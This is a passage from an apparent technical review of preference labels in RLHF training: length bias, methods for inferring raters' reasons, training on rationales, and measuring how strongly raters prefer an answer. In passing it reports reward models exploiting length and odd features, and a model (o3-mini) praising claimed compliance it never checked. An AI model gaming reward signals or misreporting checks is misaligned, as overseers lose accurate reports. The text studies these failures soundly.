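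where $d_R$ and $d_L$ are the differences in respect and length, and $w_R$ and $w_L$ are the weights. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, and the labels give no grounds for choosing between them.

Something else has to determine how the weight is split between length and respect, such as a mild penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If the differences in length and respect are the same size, each feature then contributes 0.55, and the model gives the same score to a short respectful answer and a long disrespectful one. If the difference in length is twice as large on the model's internal scale, length contributes 0.88 and respect only 0.22. The model then scores the long disrespectful answer higher by 0.66, which corresponds to odds of about two to one, although no rater expressed that preference.

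Real reward models have far more features, but the same thing can happen. *R-Align* (2026) warns that they may give too much weight to an answer's length or formatting relative to its meaning. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, report that chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, averaged 1,305 characters and rejected ones 1,124. When they trained a model on this dataset with DPO, more data eventually made the model worse, which they attribute to overfitting and to DPO exploiting length.

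A reward signal can also favor an incidental feature much odder than length. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for ChatGPT's playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI does not say the signal came from human pairwise labels, but a reward model trained on such labels could fail the same way.

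### Working backwards from the labels

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that researchers can use to look for the reasons behind choices in a finished dataset without having to guess the relevant features beforehand.

The method first converts each answer into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one list from the other describes how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

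The researchers train a sparse autoencoder to make the differences readable. This small network has an encoder that turns the 1,536 numbers into 32 features and a decoder trained to rebuild the original numbers from those features. Only about four of the features can be nonzero for a typical pair. Under that limit, the network rebuilds the numbers best when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one answer using bullet points and the other not. A feature is positive if answer A has more of the quality and negative if answer B has more.

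To name each feature, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked for a short phrase describing the difference between the two answers. A smaller model then marked which answer the phrase fitted better in 300 other pairs. If its marks did not correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers dropped the feature from their later analyses.

Only at the last step do they use the raters' choices. For each feature $j$ they fit

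$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature goes with winning once length is held equal. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula, with part of the score gap now carrying a name.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. In votes from Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. Jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In HH-RLHF, giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised the win rate by 7 points, so a model trained on those labels might learn to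 tell the user to drive to the sister's house without first asking for more details.

To see how much of the raters' behaviour the features captured, the researchers compared them with an ordinary reward model using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair that A won above one that B won. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. Across the five datasets the researchers examined most closely, the features achieved an average of 67% of the reward model's gain over chance. This share ranged from 93% on Arena, where a few describable features account for nearly everything a reward model can predict about the votes, to 30% on HH-RLHF.

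Features can predict raters' choices well without being the reasons for them. To test whether the features matched raters' reasons, the researchers used Community Alignment, a dataset in which some raters had explained their choices in writing. The method never used these explanations. In 5,000 comparisons, at least one of the four active features matched the rater's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

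The test was lenient, though, because the language model that judged the matches ignored direction. A feature about sustainability counted as a match whether the rater had praised the topic or complained about it. The features often concern what raters had in mind, but nearly 40% of the explanations matched no feature.

### What a dataset is able to measure

Because the first two steps of the method use no labels, Movva and colleagues can separate measurable preferences, the features on which the paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer won. If the two answers never differ on a value, $z_j$ is zero in every pair, so the term $\beta_j z_j$ disappears and any value of $\beta_j$ fits the data equally well. The labels then can't show whether raters care about that value. For example, if every pair about a silent relative had contained two answers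 that respected the relative's wishes, the labels would contain no information about how strongly the raters felt about respect.

Two of the seven datasets show how much the differences between answers depend on the way developers generate them. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came independently from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in substance, such as whether they discuss social justice or the environment. A developer who wants to learn about people's values could check how the answers differ before paying anyone to label them.

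### Features that accompany the reason

In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. Judging from the examples, this is probably because the answers that mentioned sustainability tended not to answer the question. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the winning answer suggested a classic tuxedo, and the losing one recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters place themselves at the political centre or on the left.

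Movva and colleagues state that their features correlate with choices and may not cause them. Controlling for length rules out only one alternative explanation. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice, so correlated features are still useful to developers. In Arena data, they found many pairs in which one answer refused an unsafe request and the voter chose the other. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. Reversing 1,000 of those labels raised its score to 46.2% with no measurable loss elsewhere, even though no one knew why the voters disliked refusals.

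### Asking a language model to guess the reason

Another approach is to show a language model the pair and the winner, and ask for an explanation. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use such explanations to compress a dataset into a short list of written principles, which developers can also use to label new data. A language model proposes principles for each pair. The algorithm groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how many labels each principle predicts correctly, and retains the best. The goal is the list $c$ of at most $n$ principles that allows a language model $M$ to reconstruct as many labels as possible:

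$$\arg\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here $p_o$ are the original labels and $p_M(c)$ are the model's choices when it follows the list.

The method often recovered the rules behind artificial labels, such as a preference for cats over dogs. The results on human labels are harder to interpret, because GPT-4o agreed with the raters about as often without any principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without principles and 66% of the time with principles derived from them, so the lists of principles clearly contain information about the data. But the researchers acknowledge that the compression loses information and that many different lists could reconstruct the same labels. For example, "respect the relative's wishes" and "ask before advising"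 would both reconstruct the label about the sister. Even a principle that everyone accepts, such as choosing the truthful answer, can cover several reasons, because people mean different things by "truthful".

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 Arena choices. They grouped the resulting 4,469 distinct preferences into categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the data covered more than 89% of those preferences. Clarity appeared in 48% of the choices, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%.

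To check GPT-4o's reasons, the researchers showed 50 people some of the comparisons, told them which answer had won, and asked them why. Participants could select several options, and they selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But they had not made the original choices, so they, like GPT-4o, were guessing. This shows that people find GPT-4o's explanations plausible, but not that the explanations are right.

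A third tool starts from a list of traits. In *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a language model marks which answer shows more of each trait, such as verbosity or politeness, and the researchers measure how well those marks agree with raters' choices. Their measure runs from −1 to 1 and combines agreement beyond chance with how often the trait distinguishes the answers. On Arena data, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. On another dataset, verbosity scored 0.30 to 0.32 for expert raters, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, which may mean the experts relied less on simple cues. The researchers warn that these figures don't establish cause or intent.

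All three research groups studied Arena votes, but one ranks clarity first, another formatting, and the third a dislike of refusals. Their different samples and filters may partly explain this. Their choice of words also matters, because many people would call an answer with headings and short lists both well formatted and clear. The votes alone can't show which description is closer to the voters' reasons.

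Experiments can settle such questions for a reward model, because researchers can edit an answer and score it again. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a suspected feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the feature matters, the first score should rise and the second should fall. Across three reward models, GPT-4o's suggested explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. Small models trained on the results of such tests did somewhat better, at 38% to 48%. Some failures may come from clumsy edits. Still, GPT-4o also supplied the reasons for the 18,319 Arena choices, so those reasons are better treated as hypotheses. Testing them would mean showing raters edited answers and collecting new labels.

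### Training on explanations

Developers can also add a rationale, a written explanation of why one answer was preferred, to each label. Just and colleagues tried this in 2024 with rationales that a language model wrote after receiving the pair and the winner. They added a term to DPO that trains the model to produce the rationale as well as the preference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \lambda \ln \pi(\rho \mid x,\, y^+ \succ y^-)\big]$$

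Here $\Delta$ is DPO's version of the score gap, $\rho$ is the rationale and $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale counts.

With GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs from one dataset to beat the starting model 60% of the time, while 3,000 pairs were enough with rationales. The average length of the model's answers fell from 2,021 to 364. The content of the rationales mattered. A model trained on rationales shuffled between examples won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the correct rationales, and a model trained on rationales with reversed meanings won 10%.

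None of this recovers the raters' reasons, because the language model that wrote the rationales was told only which answer the raters preferred. It generated one of the explanations consistent with the label, and training then relied on that explanation. Just and colleagues note, for example, that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. If the rationale for the sister example cited B's caution, the trained model would learn caution, even if the rater preferred B for another reason.

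Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used explanations from the raters themselves. They took a dataset with expert comments, had GPT-5 split each comment into separate points, and asked language models to judge the same pairs and list their own reasons. Another model matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that a model's list contains:

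$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

where $|R_k|$ is the number of human points for pair $k$ and $S_k$ is the total matching score, with partial matches counting for less than one.

In one pair, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert preferred the second answer, mainly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer too, so their labels for this pair are identical, but their reasons differed. o3 gave three of the expert's four points. o3-mini gave none of them and instead praised the emojis and a heading that described the advertisements as within the limit, without checking whether they were. Among the 19 models tested, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4.

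The researchers then trained two versions of a judge model that differed only in their reward. One version earned a reward for choosing the same answer as the rater. The other earned the product of that reward and a score for matching the rater's reasons. During training, the two versions became almost equally good at predicting the rater's choices, but their reasons diverged.

| Judge model | Rationale consistency, main dataset | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
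|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on choices only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on choices and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on choices alone moved the model's stated reasons further from the raters'. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With rationales in the reward, that share fell below 0.1%. The version trained with rationales also worked better as a reward model. A language model trained with it scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the choices-only version. On a set of hard prompts, the gain was about two points, within the margin of error.

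When the researchers rewarded only the rationale, the model reached verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, so the good reasons a model lists may not be what produced its verdict. The procedure for splitting comments also kept concrete points with evidence and removed generic subjective ones. It would keep a comment that an answer exceeds 100 characters but might remove one that the answer feels more respectful. The method may therefore work best for the reasons that are easiest to check, which are not usually the ones people mean by values.

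### Whether people know their own reasons

Collecting rationales makes sense only if raters can report why they chose as they did. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and that their explanations are mostly guesses after the fact. If they are right, a rater could prefer B because it is longer and sincerely give respect for the sister as the reason. A model trained on that rationale would learn which reasons sound good to people.

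Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested the objection directly in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and compared them with the reports. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. It fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, when the researchers excluded people who had relied on a single attribute. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research.

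Morris and colleagues also considered whether participants had inferred their weights from their own behaviour. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate estimates of the weights. These observers were less accurate than the participants, which suggests people have some direct knowledge of their reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson's claim therefore looks too strong for choices of this kind, but it is harder to report accurately why one chatbot answer seemed better than another. The participants were given a list of nine attributes, whereas a rater has to notice the relevant differences and put them into words. Nobody lists length or bold type as an attribute, and a rater may not notice their influence. Participants were also much worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had weighed all of them or used a shortcut.

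The study checked the reports against choices, so it doesn't show that reports contain information that enough choices would lack. But it needed 100 carefully varied choices per person to estimate nine weights. In chatbot data, a pair often has a single label, and the record may not identify the rater. A one-sentence explanation can narrow down the possible reasons with far less data, as long as someone checks it. A rater who cites respect for the sister as the reason for choosing B should also choose C for the brother and E for the mother. If the same rater chooses D and F, length is the better explanation.

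## How strongly an answer is preferred

A rater who could explain the choice about the sister perfectly would still produce the same triplet whether respect for her mattered to them a great deal or hardly at all. A preference label is ordinal feedback, which gives only the order of two answers. Cardinal feedback also shows how strongly the rater prefers one to the other.

In practice, training improves some of a model's answers at the expense of others, so the result depends on which improvements count for more. If a developer could train a model to give the preferred answer to every prompt, they would only need to know which answer to each prompt is preferred.

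### One medical error against two better-written answers

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate the problem with three prompts and two models. On a medical prompt, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes. On the other two prompts, B's answers have better spelling and style. If avoiding the medical error is worth 100 units and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, A is better overall by 99.6 units. But B wins two of the three labels, so a developer who counts wins will choose B.

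In the earlier 60–40 example, the majority outvoted a minority that cared more. Here nobody disagrees, and a single person who judged all three prompts consistently would produce the same misleading labels.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only ordinal labels can always find the best available model, however many labels it has. In their proof, two models differ on only two prompts. The first model gives a better answer to a medical prompt, and the second gives a better answer to a request for a poem. A health service and a writing company agree about which answer to each prompt is better, so their labels are identical. But the health service cares more about the medical prompt and so prefers the first model, while the writing company prefers the second. Any method that learns only from the labels must give both organizations the same model, so one of them doesn't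 get the model it prefers.

The argument holds only if no third available model gives the better answer to both prompts. If one did, both organisations would want it, and the labels would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such conflicts by following 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. This suggests that training trades performance on some prompts for performance on others, although the loss can also rise on an example because its label was a mistake.

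Whitfill and Slocum argue that the score gaps the Bradley–Terry model calculates from choice rates don't show how strongly people prefer an answer. In their example, nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both choice rates are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

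### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum borrow their remedy from experimental economics. They ask raters for their willingness to pay, meaning the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Amounts of money can be compared as ratios, since 5 dollars is five times 1 dollar, but nobody knows how many improvements from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale equal one from 1 to 5.

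If $w_i$ is the amount for moving from answer $y_i$ to the better answer $y_i'$, training fits the score gaps to the amounts:

$$\min_r \sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

A version for DPO replaces the gap in reward scores with DPO's own measure of that gap. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data, and if the amounts are accurate, this approach finds the most preferred available model. The scores still contain an unknown constant for each prompt, but every model has to answer every prompt, so the constants add the same total to each model's score and don't affect the ranking.

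Whitfill and Slocum then collected more than 25,000 of these judgments from five raters, on answers from Arena and Anthropic's public data. The raters reported informally that naming an amount added about 6–10% to the time per item. The amounts look sensible in the examples the paper gives. A high one, 6.34, went to a pair in which one answer explained common data structures and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. A low one, 0.13, went to two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one of which was more formal and informative. The amounts also clustered more tightly around the middle than a logistic curve would predict, with fewer extreme values, which is the evidence against the shape that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

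To test whether the amounts were more than noise, the researchers trained one model on them and another on ordinal labels alone, then used both to predict amounts on new pairs. The first model's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. The comparison favors the first model because only it was trained on amounts, and part of its advantage may come from learning how large a typical amount is.

### What training on the amounts changed

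The most direct experiment used pairs of models that differed on three prompts, few enough for a rater to say which model was better overall. Each training method chose a blend of the two models and succeeded if it gave more weight to the one the rater preferred. Across 401 cases, training on amounts succeeded 90.27% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts succeeded 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. So counting wins usually identifies the better model, but when using the amounts gives a different result, that result is usually correct.

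A second experiment took the preference strengths from a reward model instead of people, so they contained no human error. Training on these strengths produced answers with about 50% higher average reward than training on the order alone. Training with strengths also did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. These gains are roughly what we could expect from strength labels if raters could report strength perfectly.

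In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the amounts that human raters gave. The figures in every row but the last show how often the trained model ranked a pair of answers in the same order as the rater.

| Measure | Ordinal labels | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
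| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Consistent with the theory, training on stated preference strength barely changes how many pairs the model gets right, but it changes which ones. The model does better on important pairs and worse on matters of style. Weighting pairs by stated strength favours a model trained on stated strength, so the smaller gain under Claude's weighting is better evidence.

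These are weak models, though. Both methods barely beat the 50% that guessing would score on the first row. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, the setting that keeps a model near its starting point. With a tenth of the original value, the first row becomes 50.0% against 65.0%, and with two and a half times the value, both methods score 34.0%. Whitfill and Slocum give standard errors only for the experiment with 401 cases. They expanded it from one of several pilot designs after seeing promising results, and choosing a design that way tends to exaggerate the effect.

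### What the amounts mean

No rater paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which people's hypothetical amounts were fairly close to what they paid when the money was real. It is unclear how well that finding applies here, because people have far more practice pricing ordinary goods than pricing a better paragraph.

Raters may also have been measuring different things. Some named a sum of money, while others compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1, and the published dataset mixes the two. Raters agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of items that several of them judged. They earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess the conventional answer.

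The theory requires that a dollar be worth the same to a rater however much that rater has already spent, which is reasonable for small sums. Comparing raters is harder, because a dollar is worth less to someone rich. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of that rater's amounts, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. Suppose one rater's amounts are typically ten times another's. The division corrects a distortion if the first rater is just richer, but it removes the information that the 60–40 example needed if the first rater cares ten times as much. It's impossible to tell from the amounts alone which is the case.

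Whitfill and Slocum's theory treats the goal as one developer's preference, so it doesn't need to weigh people against each other. Willingness to pay can then show which prompts matter more to a given person, but it can't settle whose preferences should count for more when people disagree.

### How much the missing strengths can cost

The impossibility theorem shows that training on ordinal labels must sometimes pick the wrong model, but that model might be almost as good as the right one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) examines how much worse it can be.

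They assume that a language model learns a set of strategies in pretraining, such as answering directly or checking every step, and that post-training only decides which strategy to use for which prompts. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy, or the same random mix of strategies, for many of them. They also assume an ideal labeller, who can compare the answers from any two strategies on any prompt and never makes a mistake or gets tired.

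Choosing a strategy then resembles an election in which each prompt votes for the strategies that serve it best. Here is a version of their introductory example with numbers filled in, for a model that must use one strategy on all three prompts:

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
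| Specialised | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

The careful strategy, which Zhao and colleagues call a compromise candidate, has the highest total but doesn't come first on any prompt. RLHF follows the Borda count and picks the direct strategy, which fails completely on the third prompt.

Their main theorem covers every method of training on comparisons, including RLHF. For any pretrained model and any such method, there are utilities for which

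$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best available model}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}} \;\ge\; c\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of strategies and $c$ is a fixed positive number. The result requires far more possible prompts than strategies or distinctions the model can draw between prompts.

The proof is like a game in which an opponent moves second. In an example with 100 strategies, the prompts are divided into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Strategy 1 ranks first for prompts in group 1, strategy 2 ranks first for prompts in group 2, and so on. The training method uses all these rankings to produce a mix of strategies. At least one of the ten favourites, say strategy 7, must receive no more than a tenth of the weight.

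The opponent now sets the utilities. In group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and every other strategy almost 0. In the other nine groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. The trained model's average utility is then at most

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$$

A model that always used strategy 7 would get $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same construction gives a factor of about 50. All the comparisons were correct, but they did not show that only group 7 had anything at stake.

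The theorem describes a worst case, in which the opponent chooses the utilities after seeing what the training method does, whereas nobody designs real users' needs to defeat an algorithm. There is also no agreed way to count the strategies in a real language model, so the theorem doesn't predict how much any particular chatbot loses. A model that could recognise the ten groups could use each group's favourite strategy and lose nothing. Still, the theorem rules out a general guarantee that more or cleaner comparisons will bring a model close to the best available one.

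Noisy labels can reveal more than perfect ones, because the rate of inconsistent choices may indicate how close two answers are. But the developer has to know how noise relates to utility. If raters choose each answer with a probability equal to its share of the two answers' combined utility, they pick an answer worth 0.9 over one worth 0.1 in 90% of cases, and one worth 0.009 over one worth 0.001 just as often. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this rule the loss can grow in proportion to the number of strategies, which is faster than the square root of that number.

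A little cardinal feedback, meaning feedback on how strongly a rater prefers an answer, removes most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting theory result that the loss stays within a constant factor if the number of questions about strength grows with the square of the logarithm of $m$. A developer might ask raters to flag especially poor answers, or to say how much better one answer is than the other on selected pairs.

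Zhao and colleagues also suggest backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck or undo its own work, as a real compromise candidate. Backtracking wastes time on easy problems but helps solve some hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as a human rater would. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. The test didn't use human raters, and because both answers in each pair were correct, it couldn't measure the benefit of backtracking when a direct answer would have been wrong. Still, the test shows how comparisons on individual questions can discourage a behavior that helps across many questions.

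### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Graded scales are the cheapest way to ask about strength, since raters only have to click a different button. As Lambert reports, developers often discard the grade. Those who keep it usually change the training loss in one of two ways. If $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and $m$ is now a number that stands for the grade, the two losses are

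$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\ln \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -m \ln \sigma(\Delta)$$

A pair with a gap of 1.10 has an ordinary loss of 0.29. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.64, which pushes the model to widen the gap. A weight of 3, without the margin, raises the loss to 0.86 and has the same effect as including the pair three times. Weights matter most when the model can't satisfy every label. In the 60–40 example, if the majority's labels had weight 1 and the minority's had weight 10, the model would correctly rank B first.

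Meta tried margins in *Llama 2* (2023), whose raters used a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Average accuracy on helpfulness rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with a small one and 62.9% with a large one. Margins also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, which the developers warned might cause problems for reinforcement learning. As their chatbot improved, raters gave a growing share of pairs the lowest grade, so binary labels would have recorded more and more near-ties as clear wins. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta dropped the margin because its benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew.

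*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) takes preference strengths from reward models rather than raters. Adding margins to all the data helped, but adding them only to pairs with strong preferences made little difference, because the scores for those pairs were already far apart.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful comparison of the two losses on human grades. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers and judged one "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, which the researchers coded as 1, 2 and 3. They trained reward models with each loss and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with known winners. They then repeated the comparison with reward models that had first learned to predict helpfulness ratings for individual answers.

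| Loss | Trained on comparisons only | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Using the grades as weights helped by about one point, while using them as margins helped little or not at all. When the researchers used the same three losses in DPO, the resulting language models performed almost identically on Arena-Hard, with win rates of 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%.

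The raters often disagreed about the grades. Agreement on their raw labels was 0.489, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.878 after the researchers kept only the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped pairs where even those labels differed widely or averaged close to zero. This filtering can also delete the information that grades are meant to provide. If three raters find A slightly better and a fourth finds B much better, the researchers would discard the fourth label and record a slight preference for A.

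The developer also chooses the number assigned to each grade, since raters don't say how many slight improvements equal a large one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a scheme with weights of 1, 3 and 10 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", while Wang and colleagues used 1, 2 and 3. Suppose 80% of raters find A slightly better and 20% find B much better. With a top weight of 3, the totals are 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so the model prefers A. A top weight of 10 raises B's total to 2.0, and the model prefers B instead.

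The grade "much better" is also unclear. A rater might use it for two poems of very different quality and for two answers about a drug dose, one of which is dangerous. The grade describes how far apart the answers are for that prompt, and the rater may not have considered how much the prompt matters.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose a question that avoids numbers altogether. A labeller sees two pairs, each with a winner, and says which preference is stronger. If A beats B more strongly than C beats D, then

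$$r(A) - r(B) > r(C) - r(D)$$

and training uses the smaller gap as a minimum for the larger one. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so a labeller could weigh the drug dose against the poem directly.

In their tests, a small model trained this way beat an ordinary DPO model in 62.4% of comparisons. Models trained with numerical strengths won 61.3% when the strengths were used as margins and 53.7% when they were used as weights, the reverse of the order that Wang and colleagues found for reward models. With labels from GPT-4.1-mini on 5,000 pairs, the figures were 62.2%, 56.9% and 50.7%, although all the methods scored about the same on RewardBench. Language models supplied the strengths and another reward model judged the results, so these tests did not check the claim that people find this question easier to answer consistently.

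### Response times

How long a rater hesitates might also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, and it takes almost no effort to record. Psychologists often explain the connection with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person deciding between two answers accumulates evidence, with random fluctuations, until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. The total usually takes longer to reach a threshold when the answers are closer in value.

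Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version of this model. If $\Delta$ is the true score gap and the thresholds are one unit from the starting point, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\Delta}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh \Delta}{\Delta}$$

where $T$ is the decision time. The choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the factor of 2. A gap of 3 leads to choosing A 99.8% of the time and a gap of 6 to choosing it more than 99.99% of the time, so it would take thousands of labels to distinguish them. The average decision times are 0.33 and 0.17 units, which a much smaller sample could separate.

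Response times therefore help most where choices are nearly unanimous. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds this, in theory and in experiments. For simple reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, while the error with response times grows far more slowly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that adapt to a new kind of rater from a few examples. It proves that binary labels alone can't make this adaptation work for every rater and that adding response times can.

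These results assume that the drift-diffusion model is right. Response times also include the time spent reading the chatbot's answers, which Sawarni and colleagues note may depend on the text, and some people are slower than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that makes much weaker assumptions. It compares each rater's times only with that rater's other times, and trains the reward model to assign larger gaps between the two answers' rewards when the choice was faster. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% as much data as ordinary training to reach the same performance.

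Kaufmann and colleagues then tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with labels from 227 people and four labels per pair. Real response times did not help, perhaps because they included the time raters spent filling in grades, categories and justifications. Raters' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the RewardBench score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four raters raised it by 3.0 points.

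Agreement was the most useful signal in that test, but it has the same limitation as choice rates. Four raters would agree about both the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice. Response times could even make the spelling error look more important, because a rater can spot a misspelled word at a glance but may need a minute to notice that a dose is wrong. Both signals measure how easily people can tell two answers apart, which is related to, but not the same as, how much the difference matters.

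### The case for plain comparisons

Developers have generally avoided asking how strongly raters prefer an answer because they expect the responses to be noisy, expect raters to use any scale differently, and don't want to make the task harder. The evidence supports the first two worries more than the third. Raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* agreed only moderately on graded preferences, and the amounts in Whitfill and Slocum's data needed rescaling for each rater. The extra time was small, at 6–10%, though that estimate comes from informal reports by five people.

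A noisy signal can still be useful, however. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model only on ratings of individual answers, the kind of absolute score that comparisons were supposed to replace. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, about the same as their best model trained only on comparisons, even though that model had the advantage of graded labels. With well-trained raters and careful filtering, the label format seems to matter less than the usual argument for comparisons suggests.

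A better argument for plain comparisons is that recording strength of preference has made little difference in practice. The gains on human data are typically around one point, and Meta found that they shrank as it collected more labels. But RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the right answer, and it counts trivial and dangerous mistakes equally. A model that stops missing the medical error but misjudges two more matters of style therefore gets a lower score. In Whitfill and Slocum's results, a difference of 0.5 points with all pairs weighted equally became 3 or 4 points when important pairs counted for more.

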